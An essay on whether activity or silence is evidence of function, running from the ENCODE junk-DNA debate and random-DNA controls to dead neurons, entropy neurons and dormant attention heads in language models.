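Dan Graur and colleagues attacked ENCODE's conclusion in 2013, and Doolittle and Brunet later restated the logical objection that active DNA need not matter to the organism, even if DNA that matters is usually active. Suppose that 10% of the genome is functional and active, and that another 70% is active by accident. ENCODE would then have found about 80% of the genome active, but only an eighth of the active DNA would be functional.

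Accidents like this are likely in a cell. Transcription factors recognise short sequences and tolerate some variation in them, so three billion base pairs will contain many matches by chance. ENCODE required signals to be reproducible, which guards against measurement errors but doesn't exclude chance matches. A chance match sits in the same place in every cell of the body, and the same protein may attach to it each time someone repeats the experiment.

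Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE's reading. They challenged the argument from large genomes by arguing that extra sets of chromosomes explain some of them, though this doesn't explain the genome sizes of the onion's relatives. They also objected that tests of conservation depend on the assumption that the remains of transposable elements have no function. They considered the activity too precise to dismiss, because it differs between cell types and tissues. These differences are weaker evidence of function than they may seem, because liver cells and brain cells contain different transcription factors, so a chance binding site can easily be active in one and silent in the other.

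In ENCODE's own data, some kinds of activity appear to be better evidence of function than others. Sites where a transcription factor had attached showed more signs of purifying selection than unoccupied sites that matched its preferred sequence equally well. For newly discovered RNA, the researchers found no genome-wide evidence of selection across mammals. This seriously weakens the case for function, because RNA was the largest contributor to the 80.4%.

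Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, asked what would happen if someone repeated ENCODE on a species with a much larger genome than ours. If the number of "functional elements" stayed about the same, the rest of the larger genome would be junk or have some structural role that doesn't depend on coded information. If the number rose with genome size, the species might be more complex than we are, ENCODE's definition might include many sites that biologists wouldn't normally call functional, or larger genomes might spread the same functions over more DNA. Doolittle finds good arguments for the last two explanations.

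Cells transcribe many long RNA molecules that code for no protein, and disrupting one of them often has no visible effect. Chris Ponting and colleagues have suggested that each contributes slightly to an organism's fitness and that together they contribute a lot. Doolittle and Brunet object that the lungfish genome is about 36 times the size of ours. If a similar share of it is transcribed, each stretch must contribute about 36 times less, and new DNA must have become useful almost as soon as it was added. Smaller contributions are also more likely to fall below about 1/Nₑ, the threshold under which selection can no longer preserve them.

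ENCODE's researchers conceded part of this. Doolittle and Brunet note that in a 2014 review, Manolis Kellis and other project members acknowledged the gap between laboratory measures of function and the evolutionary meaning of the word, and recommended combining biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence. In *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), Kellis and colleagues answered the complaint that ENCODE had confused causal roles with selected effects. They agreed that their catalogue mixes the two, but defended including both because genetic differences in either kind of DNA can affect human traits and disease.

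This is a good reason to have the catalogue, but it leaves the 80.4% figure as only weak evidence against junk DNA. The concession may not go far enough, since detecting RNA doesn't show that the RNA has a causal role in anything.

By 2020 the project was using a narrower definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires a functional element to specify a molecular product, or to have a biochemical activity with a "mechanistic" role in regulating genes or the genome. A histone mark alone would no longer be enough. The first half is still loose, since an accidental transcript is arguably a molecular product too. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes nearly a million human sites as "candidate" regulatory elements that "may serve functional roles", which is a much more defensible description of what the tests found.

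### How active is DNA with no history?

The argument over ENCODE lacked a control. Nobody knew how much activity to expect from DNA that does nothing, so nobody could say whether 80.4% was high or low. *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (Camellato, Brosh and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment proposed by the computational biologist Sean Eddy. Researchers would put pieces of random DNA, each around a million bases (chemical units) long, into a cell and compare their activity with that of the cell's own genome. If the random DNA were just as active, activity would be no evidence of function. This kind of control is easy to get for a neural network, because a researcher can test an untrained copy, but biologists have to build the DNA.

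The early results came from baker's yeast, which can take up and copy long pieces of foreign DNA. Gvozdenov and colleagues (2023) gave yeast a random sequence of 18,000 bases, and much of it was active. Camellato and colleagues cite similar results for other DNA that had not evolved to work in yeast: a sequence of 244,000 bases that engineers had designed to store data, and chromosomes from humans and bacteria.

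Camellato and colleagues wanted to test the same sequence in yeast and in a mammal. They took 100,667 bases of human DNA containing *HPRT1*, a gene for an enzyme that helps cells recycle the building blocks of DNA, and reversed the order of the bases. They did not also swap each base for its partner on the other strand (A pairs with T, and C with G). Doing both would have given the other strand of the same gene, because cells read the two strands in opposite directions. Reversing the order alone destroyed the gene and its control sequences but kept the proportions of the bases, the runs of a single base and the spacing of the repeats.

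They assembled the reversed DNA from 28 synthetic pieces. They tested it in yeast, both as a separate circle of DNA and as part of a chromosome, and inserted it at two places in the genome of mouse embryonic stem cells. The ordinary human gene, used for comparison, worked normally in the mouse cells, which survived in a medium that kills cells without a working copy of the gene.

The yeast cells transcribed the human sequence and the reversed sequence about as heavily as their own genome, which is packed with genes. For their length, both sequences had about three times as many places where transcription started as the yeast genome has on average. The activity largely failed to match the known parts of the human gene. It also looked the same in repeated experiments, and the peaks of RNA appeared in the same places whether the DNA was a separate circle or part of a chromosome. The reversed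 DNA would therefore have met ENCODE's standard of a reproducible signature, although it had no evolutionary history.

Some of this accidental activity was useful. The researchers chose eight of the new starting points, four in each sequence, and next to each they placed a gene that the yeast needed to grow without the nutrient histidine. The yeast grew in every case. For one of the starting points in the human sequence, deleting either of two yeast transcription factors slowed the growth, so this starting point depended on particular yeast proteins even though it had never evolved to work in yeast. A biologist who found it in a natural genome would probably take it for an evolved control sequence.

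In the mouse cells, the reversed DNA was silent. Across repeated experiments, between zero and four fragments of RNA matched it, while 10 to 30 is typical for gene-free stretches of the mouse genome of about the same length. The researchers considered whether the cells were suppressing it. Reversal turns every G followed by C into a C followed by G, a combination that is rare in mammals and can attract proteins that silence DNA. The reversed sequence had 4,499 of these CG pairs, compared with 1,202 in the original, and it carried a histone mark associated with silencing. When the researchers built a version with no CG pairs, the mark disappeared but the DNA stayed silent.

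This result supports the ENCODE defenders' case. If DNA without an evolutionary history is inactive in mammals, the activity of human DNA needs some explanation other than chance. A lack of binding sites doesn't explain the reversed DNA's inactivity, because a computer search found 707 likely sites for mammalian transcription factors in it, compared with 1,132 in the original. Scattered sites are apparently not enough to start transcription in these cells, which may need several of the right sites close together.

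But the reversed DNA was only one sequence in one type of cell. Camellato and colleagues note that transcripts of the less conserved kind start only once every 50,000 to 100,000 bases in the human genome, so a stretch of this length might be silent by chance. Other types of cell might also transcribe it more. In fruit flies, short random sequences could switch on genes during development, though they did little in early embryos. Camellato and colleagues suggest that transcription well above the level in their reversed DNA "may well be functional". Their yeast results are a good reason for caution, since DNA with no evolutionary history was as active there as the yeast's own genes.

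### A randomised human genome

Nobody has yet built a random genome, but Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, estimated what one would do. They used Puffin-D, a neural network trained on measurements of where transcription starts in human cells. It takes in 100,000 bases at a time and predicts how much transcription will start at each one. One of the researchers was Marcel Dinger, who had defended ENCODE with Mattick in 2013.

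They first checked Puffin-D against the experiment in mouse cells. It correctly predicted transcription from the ordinary human gene and none from either reversed version. They then divided the human genome into blocks of 100,000 bases, reversed each block and ran the model on all of them. They also shuffled the genome in four ways. Two of the shuffles preserved how often each base follows each other base, and the other two preserved only the numbers of the four bases. One shuffle of each kind preserved these properties within windows of 100 bases, and the other mixed the sequence over much longer distances.

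| Sequence | Transcription start sites | Share of the real genome's predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Real genome, measured in one type of cell | 2,218,983 | 98% |
| Real genome, predicted | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled locally, keeping pairs of bases | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled globally, keeping pairs of bases | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Shuffled locally, keeping single bases | 8,498 | 0.4% |
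| Shuffled globally, keeping single bases | 101 | 0.004% |

The reversed human genome had less than a quarter as many transcription start sites as the real one. Start sites tend to occur in groups, and the number of groups fell proportionally even more, from 287,993 to 47,125. If transcription were pure noise, reversing the DNA should have made little difference. The real order of the bases must therefore contain something that makes transcription start more often, at least if Puffin-D is right.

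The predicted groups in the reversed genome were about 66,000 bases apart on average. If they were scattered at random, roughly one in five stretches of 100,000 bases would contain none. The single silent sequence in the mouse cells is therefore compatible with a genome in which half a million start sites arise by accident.

None of this shows that the extra transcription has a function. Adey and colleagues suggest several ways in which natural selection could have produced it. Many of the RNA molecules might have unidentified functions, although most of them show little sign of conservation. Transcription itself might be useful, for example because the enzyme pushes aside proteins attached to the DNA, in which case the sequence of the RNA wouldn't matter. Many of the transcription starts might lie in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the transcription of genes elsewhere on the chromosome.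 The last two ideas fit evidence that the sequences where noncoding RNAs start are better conserved than the RNAs themselves. All three explanations require benefits large enough for selection to act on in a population with a small Nₑ.

The other possibility is mutation bias. Some mutations are more common than others, and over time this affects which short sequences a genome contains. If the common mutations produce sequences that start transcription, a genome will have more start sites than random DNA even if none of them is useful. The shuffled genomes kept more start sites when the shuffle preserved more of the local pattern, which is consistent with this explanation. But the strongest bias in human DNA is the loss of CG pairs, and removing them from the reversed *HPRT1* sequence did not make it active, which is some evidence against mutation bias.

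Mutation bias also makes it hard to choose the right control. Useless DNA in a human cell consists largely of decaying transposable elements, altered over millions of years by the same mutations as the rest of the genome, rather than random bases. A control for junk should ideally share that history except for any selection, and none of the scrambled genomes does. The estimate of accidental start sites ranges from 101 to more than half a million depending on how the genome is scrambled, and the true figure for human junk could be higher than any of these estimates.

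Austen Ganley, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *“Dark” or “Junk”?* (Cai, 2026) that biologists would first need a fairly precise understanding of which sequences start transcription. They could then estimate how many transcription starts mutation bias might produce overall, but Ganley doubts they could separate bias from selection for any particular transcript.

Even if selection maintained all the extra start sites, most of the genome could still be junk. If each group of start sites needed 300 bases around it, the groups that Puffin-D predicts in the real genome would take up about 3% of it, and the more numerous groups in the laboratory measurements about 7%. A useful start site can produce a very long transcript that does nothing. The number of start sites is also a poor guide to how much of the genome gets transcribed, because that depends on how far the enzyme travels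 after each start.

### How far to trust the prediction

Adey and colleagues checked Puffin-D only against reversed sequences that were silent. A model that tended to predict too little transcription in unfamiliar DNA would also have passed that test. Puffin-D's developers had found that it performed well on synthetic random promoters, which are short sequences for starting transcription, and it clearly doesn't predict that all unfamiliar DNA is silent. But nobody has tested its prediction of half a million starts in a reversed human genome.

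The researchers asked whether transposable elements, which carry sequences for their own transcription, caused the extra starts. Repeated sequences, most of them transposable elements, make up 40.3% of the genome but contain only 6.5% of the predicted start sites and 9.8% of the measured ones. Shuffling only the repeats raised the number of starts inside them from about 147,000 to 256,000. The transcription that starts in repeats therefore looks like background and is too rare to explain the excess.

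Adey and colleagues describe the effect of randomising the repeats as small, yet the total number of predicted starts fell by more than half. Nearly two-thirds of the starts in the unchanged DNA between the repeats disappeared. The researchers infer that cells don't treat repeats and their neighbours independently. Puffin-D may also become less reliable when part of its input is unlike anything in its training data. If so, it would probably also undercount start sites in a completely scrambled genome, and the true level of noise would be higher than a quarter.

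The model seems reliable on real human DNA. On three chromosomes left out of its training, it reproduced an unusual pattern in which the distances between groups of start sites cluster around three values: under 100 bases, about 300, and about 15,000. The researchers found the same pattern in laboratory data once they ignored the weakest signals. Most of the shuffled genomes also showed it, although their longest distances were even longer. Shuffling had destroyed nearly everything that natural selection could have favoured, so an orderly arrangement of activity need not be a sign of selection.

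The conclusion applies only to where transcription starts. Adey and colleagues mention that Luthra and colleagues, who used a different neural network to predict chromatin states, found similar patterns in real and random DNA. Adey and colleagues think this is because any DNA in a cell has to take on some chromatin structure, whether or not it contains useful information. That seems plausible, and it weakens the case for counting histone marks, the second-largest contributor to ENCODE's total, as evidence of function.

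Better tests are becoming possible. Puffin-D combines data from many cell types, so it can't show whether some are noisier than others. *A comprehensive map of the sequence basis of transcription initiation in humans* (He, Tian and Kundaje, 2026) describes newer models trained on more than 200 experiments covering all the major human organs. Running scrambled genomes through these models would show how much background activity varies between cell types. Brett Adey is also studying a line of human cells that contains DNA from *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant. Plant DNA evolved, but not to work in human cells, and experiments with it would not depend on a model's predictions for unfamiliar sequences.

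Activity is more informative when researchers measure how strong it is and compare it with a suitable background. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 1,000 well-documented human genes of each of several kinds with stretches of the same length from outside known genes, using up to ten stretches per gene. The comparison covered 30 measures, including histone marks, loose packaging and the highest level of transcription in any of 211 tissue and cell samples. Transcription level and evolutionary conservation separated genes from background most strongly and consistently, and the paper recommends using both. But biologists often discover genes because cells transcribe them heavily, so transcription probably looks more reliable here than it would for unstudied DNA.

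## Silence as evidence: neurons that never fire

Active DNA can still be junk, so ENCODE's measurements left the question of function open. A neuron's silence seems to be better evidence about function, because a neuron whose output is exactly zero on a text adds nothing to the residual stream and has no causal role in the model's response to that text. But the silence may depend on which texts the researchers tried. A neuron that responds only to Basque verse would be silent throughout a sample that contained none.

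### How a neuron dies

The rule that turns negative sums into zero is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A neuron with weights w and a constant term b (its bias) takes in a vector x and computes:

y = w·x + b and output = max(0, y)

If y is well below zero, a slight change in w or b leaves the output at zero. The loss doesn't change either, so the gradient is zero. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, write the update for a single neuron as:

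w_new = w + η·(d − output)·f′(y)·x

Here d is the target output for the training example, and f′(y) is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive y and 0 for negative y. The bias follows the same rule without the x. An example on which the neuron is silent therefore changes neither its weights nor its bias.

One oversized step can silence a neuron permanently. Suppose its only input always lies between 0 and 1, and w = 0.5 and b = 0, so the neuron fires on every positive input. If an example with x = 1 produces a correction of −1, w becomes −0.5 and b becomes −1. The sum is now −1 or lower for every input, and no later example can correct it. Weight decay that multiplies w and b by the same factor doesn't help, because the sum stays negative. The neuron can recover only if changes in earlier layers change its range of inputs.

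Douglas and Yu think slow learning explains much of what people call dying. In their simplified model, each step multiplies the error in most of a neuron's weights by about 1 − η·P, where η is the learning rate and P is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs therefore needs about 50 times as many steps as one that fires on half of them. This would also slow a useful neuron that responds to something rare.

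*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines death relative to an input. It occurs when all the derivatives with respect to a layer's weights and biases are zero for that input. A neuron that is dead for every input in one collection can therefore be alive for some inputs in another.

### Silent for 20 million tokens

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) drew attention to dead neurons in these models. It examined OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and nobody has to choose a threshold for counting it as inactive. The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, legal documents, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and computer code.

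In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live ones also fired least often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with words and short phrases, which are few enough that many of them can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers deal with a much wider range of meanings, so each neuron has to respond to several. The researchers found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that responded to one to five particular tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

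The researchers suggest that the silent neurons may be completely dead, so that no text could activate them, or may respond to patterns so rare that none appeared in 20 million tokens. The word detectors make the second explanation a serious possibility, since a neuron that responds only to one unusual token would be silent in any sample without it. They also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. A test that skipped those positions would have counted these neurons as dead.

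The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, although smaller and larger OPT models did. It applies normalisation after the attention heads and neurons instead of before them. The number of dead neurons may therefore depend on a fairly minor design choice as well as on how many patterns there are to represent.

### What zero firings can rule out

Suppose that a neuron fires on a proportion p of tokens and that the tokens are independent. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with silence, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

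(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 20 million tokens, the limit is 3 firings in 20 million. A neuron firing at that rate would have fired 27,000 times in the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training text. Gradient descent would have had many chances to make it useful.

The limit applies to a single neuron, and most of OPT's silent neurons must fire far less often than that, if they fire at all. A neuron at the limit has a 95% chance of firing at least once in the sample, so for each one that stayed silent, about 19 others should have fired. In a layer where only 30% of the neurons fired, at most about 1.6% of the layer could be neurons that active that stayed silent by chance, which is about 2% of the silent neurons. Ruling out a rate of one firing in a billion tokens would have taken three billion tokens, 150 times as many as the researchers used.

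But tokens in real text aren't independent. The Basque-verse neuron might fire on every line of a poem and never in a court judgment, so the number of separate texts matters more than the number of tokens. If each text had 2,048 tokens, the most that OPT can take in at once, the sample would contain fewer than 10,000 texts. By the same formula, a neuron that stayed silent throughout the sample could still fire in about 3 texts in every 10,000, or about 15,000 texts in a training set of 100 billion tokens. At 100 firings per text, that is 1.5 million firings, a hundred times the limit from the simple calculation.

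Even this is optimistic, because texts from one source resemble each other. No calculation of this kind covers a type of text missing from the sample.

### Looking for an input that works

Ablation can't settle the matter, since setting a zero to zero changes nothing. The neuron's weights can sometimes settle it. In most OPT models, each vector passes through a normalisation layer before the neurons receive it. Researchers can fold that layer's own adjustable constants into w and b, after which the vector's length is at most √d, where d is the number of entries. The largest sum that any input could produce is then:

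largest possible y = |w|·√d + b

A neuron can't fire on any text if √d times the length of its weight vector, plus its bias, is zero or less, where d is the number of inputs to the neuron. In the smallest OPT model, d is 768 and √d is about 27.7, so a neuron with weights of length 1 and a bias of −30 could never fire.

If the bias were −6, the neuron would fire only when w·x exceeded 6. For random vectors of the permitted length, w·x would typically be within 1 or 2 of zero and would exceed 6 only about once in a billion times. The neuron would probably stay silent through 20 million random vectors, but any vector pointing closely enough in the direction of w would activate it. We couldn't tell from the weights whether any text produces such a vector.

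A researcher can search for a text that makes the neuron fire. The search should try to raise y, the sum before the ReLU, because the output is flat at zero and doesn't show which changes would help. Starting from an ordinary text, a program can calculate which token substitutions would raise y, make the best one and repeat. Trying every token in the vocabulary by itself would also be easy, and should expose many of the detectors for rare words. Finding one text that works proves that the neuron isn't completely dead, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it is, because the program might have missed a text that works.

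A successful search can also mislead, because the program may find a string of nonsense that no person would ever write. The neuron can then fire, but it has no role in how the model handles ordinary language. For models with public training text, such as the Pythia family, researchers could run the finished model on that text and record which neurons fire. A neuron that is silent on all of it contributes nothing to the finished model's predictions on that text, though it may have been active earlier in training.

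### When "off" is a matter of degree

Most newer models don't use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes a gated design called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted of its kind, and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Each neuron computes two sums from the same input, u and g, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth curve:

output = u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e^(−g))

For large positive g, the curve is close to g itself. For negative g, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28 at g = −1.28, then rises towards zero without reaching it. At g = −5 it is still −0.03. The output is exactly zero only if one of the two sums is exactly zero, so a count of "never active" neurons depends on how small an output the researcher treats as zero. Attention heads with near-zero output raise the same problem.

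*Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron in a LLaMA model as active when SiLU(g) is above zero. But the neuron's output is SiLU(g) × u, so if u is 10, a neuron with g = −1.28 counts as inactive and outputs −2.8, while one with g = 0.1 counts as active and outputs only 0.5. Values below zero may also carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied neurons whose input sums have an unusual distribution, and found much more of this structure in the negative range in models with smooth activation functions than in ReLU models such as OPT.

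Neurons can still die with a smooth curve, even though it lets some gradient through when g is negative. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traced these deaths to Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for large models. Unlike AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, Muon processes a whole matrix of weights together, so a neuron whose gradients are much smaller than its neighbours' can receive very small updates. It then learns little and contributes little, which keeps its gradients small.

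Dewulf and colleagues looked for such neurons in two published models. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical output was below 5% of the layer's median and its share of Muon's update would be less than 1% of the average neuron's for both sets of incoming weights.

Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, had about 5,600 dead neurons out of 524,288, or roughly 1%, most of them in the first ten layers. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers consist of many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Its first layer is an ordinary one with 8,192 neurons, about 28% of which were dead. The researchers found no dead neurons in the small networks, as their explanation predicts, because the shape of those weight matrices makes Muon's updates even.

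They repeated the count on web pages, mathematics and computer code. In Rnj-1, 99.7% of the neurons that were dead on at least one of the four data sets were dead on all four, so it is unlikely that many of them specialise in one of these subjects. The result is weaker evidence that they don't respond to very rare patterns, because the test uses each neuron's root-mean-square output, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. A neuron that was silent except on one token in 10 million, where its output was 100 times the typical size for its layer, would have a root-mean-square output of about 3% of the typical level, low enough to pass for dead.

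Gradients provide information that silence alone doesn't, but they can also mislead. In later layers of Rnj-1, some neurons had large outputs and very small updates. They may represent something the model had already learned well, leaving almost no gradient to change their weights. Dewulf and colleagues call their check of published models preliminary, partly because they couldn't follow those neurons through training.

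In the researchers' own training runs with the Muon optimiser, the weakest neurons collapsed early and never recovered. When they changed the optimiser to give every neuron an update of equal size, the dead neurons disappeared and the loss of a 340-million-parameter model fell from 2.591 to 2.561. The change affected every neuron, so the improvement may not come entirely from the revived ones. Still, the result suggests that dead neurons often result from a failure of training. This is a plausible alternative to the idea that the early layers of the OPT language models had more neurons than they needed, though OPT's neurons may have died for other reasons.

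### Dead units in a measuring tool

Reports of dead "features" or "latents" usually describe units in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each unit will match one recognisable concept. Some units never fire, but they are not part of the model, so they are not evidence that any part of it is useless.

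*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how misleading a count of dead units could be. Autoencoders with the same design and settings had almost no dead units on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The difference comes from the vectors inside each model. If a few entries are always very large, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Units that point the same way then fire on every input, while units that point the opposite way have a negative sum for every input and are dead before training starts.

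Developers treat dead units as a fault in the autoencoder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test for autoencoders, counts them as wasted capacity and a sign of training problems. If 70% of the units in a 32,000-unit dictionary are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts.

The zero-count problem applies here too, since researchers usually call a unit dead if it doesn't fire over a fixed number of tokens. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a unit that matches a raised hemidiaphragm, half of the muscle under the lungs. It was one of the easiest units to interpret, but it fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. In about one in five random tests of 5,000 samples, it would not have fired at all.

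### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons fire strongly and still seem to do nothing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one while looking for neurons that recur in separately trained models (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). They took large weights as a sign of importance because of weight decay. Most of the neurons they found this way responded to the marker at the start of a text. But one neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 had some of the largest weights in the model and almost no direct effect on which token the model predicted.

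To make a prediction, the model multiplies its final vector by a large matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the smallest GPT-2, the vector can vary in 768 independent directions, about a dozen of which hardly affect the scores. Neurons like this one write almost entirely in those directions. Researchers often multiply a neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix to find out what it does, and anyone who did this with these neurons would conclude that they do almost nothing.

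But just before the matrix, a normalisation layer divides the vector by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its entries vary. A neuron that adds a large amount in one of the ineffective directions raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the vector. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is less confident. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.

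Gurnee and colleagues showed that forcing the neuron to high values had this effect, but warned that the model might not normally use it that way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested the model's normal behaviour in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They replaced a neuron's output with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once as usual and once with the normalisation layer's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, in some cases nearly all. About 80% of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

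The strongest of the six acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing a very large loss when it is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where a model tends to become very sure that the repetition will continue. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a passage of 100 tokens twice and stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions it fell by up to 20%.

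Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism most directly in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They gradually replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2's normalisation layers with a constant, retraining the model briefly as they went. Replacing the output of any of three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original model but made no difference in the altered one. Retraining alone weakened this effect, but only the constant divisor eliminated it. The neurons therefore lost their causal role because another part of the model had changed. The altered model was also overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' lost role is only part of the reason.

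More recent models have entropy neurons too. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied several models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One prompt contains the claim that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by the start of the same sentence. Phi-1.5 normally completes the sentence with "English", but copies "Japanese" when its entropy neurons are ablated.

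Such switches were rare: of Phi-1.5's answers that had matched neither the prompt nor its own knowledge, 2.5% changed to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% when the same number of random neurons were ablated. An experimenter who checked only whether most answers stayed the same would have found almost no effect. Large weights aren't a dependable clue either. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons have smaller outgoing weights than other neurons in their layer, so the search that led Gurnee and colleagues to their first example would probably have missed them.

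## Attention heads that appear idle

An ordinary attention head cannot switch off as a ReLU neuron can, because at every token it averages information from the text, whether or not that information is useful. Yet many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which usually carries little meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave it at least 80% of their attention on average. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and they disagree about whether the heads that use it are surplus, damaged or doing something useful by contributing little.

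### How a head can add almost nothing

For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the token at position i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including i, which gives a score s for each. It then turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

a_j = e^(s_j) ÷ (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_i)) and output = a_1·v_1 + … + a_i·v_i

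A head's attention weights are always positive and add up to one. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change them, because it divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. A head therefore can't give every token zero weight. Its output will be small only if the values cancel out or nearly all the weight falls on tokens whose values are close to zero.

Suppose a text has four tokens and each token's value is a vector of two numbers. The first token's value is (0.02, 0.01), and the others are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). If all four attention scores are equal, each token gets a quarter of the weight and the output is about (0.76, 1.50). If the first token's score is 6 and the rest are 0, the first token gets 99.3% of the weight and the output is about (0.03, 0.02), which is roughly 46 times shorter. The head still computes a weighted average, but it adds almost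 nothing to the residual stream.

The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it. It also contains no information about the rest of the text, because it can't attend to later tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are unusually small. The keys still produce high attention scores despite their size, because they point in nearly the same direction as the later tokens' queries.

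An attention head that stays idle by putting nearly all its weight on the first token must give that token a higher score as the text gets longer. To keep 99% of the weight there when n other tokens each score 0, the head needs a first-token score of ln(99n), which is 5.7 for three other tokens and 11.5 for a thousand.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied how training produces this arrangement, using a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each character in a string usually depends only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger characters, the next character copies the one just before the trigger. They trained a model with one layer and one head on such strings. The neurons learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. At every character except the triggers, the head attended mostly to a marker at the start of the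 string. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the ordinary predictions.

Two changes reinforced each other during training. Where the neurons could already predict the next character, anything the head added made the prediction worse, so gradient descent moved the head's attention to the token with the smallest value. The more attention that token received, the more its value interfered, so training shrank the value further. When Guo and colleagues replaced the formula for the attention weights with one that allows all of them to be zero, the model still solved the task, but no sink formed and the marker's value did not shrink. This is good evidence about the cause, but the model was tiny. The same two changes appear in checkpoints of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters.

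### Finding inactive heads by their output

I will call a head inactive on a text if its output there is very small. Zeroing that output should change little. *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this and compared two ways of finding inactive heads.

 One method looks at attention and counts a head as inactive if its average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. The other looks at output, and counts a head as inactive if:

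average length of the head's output ÷ average length for all heads in the layer < τ

With a threshold τ of 0.1, for example, a head is inactive if its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average. The researchers zeroed the heads that each method picked out and gave the models four multiple-choice tests. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero, on average, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's:

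| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by output size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.8% | 14.9% |

Attention to the first token works almost as well as output size in the two Llama 3 models, but it nearly fails in Qwen2.5 7B, which tends to use the second token as its sink. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 divide their attention between two sinks. Output size doesn't depend on where the sink is or whether there is one. The attention method also needs a new threshold for each model and set of questions, whereas the same range of output thresholds worked for all of them. When they chose heads by output size, the researchers could zero more than 14% of the heads in every model and keep average accuracy within 1%.

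The method chooses which heads to discard separately for each input, so the result does not show that developers could delete 14% of the heads. One of the tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In OLMo 2 7B, 16.5% of the heads were inactive on an average MMLU question, at one fixed threshold. Only one of the model's 1,024 heads was inactive on all 14,042 questions, and 29 were inactive on at least 95% of them. The method also has to compute a head's output before deciding whether to discard it, so in this form it saves no computation.

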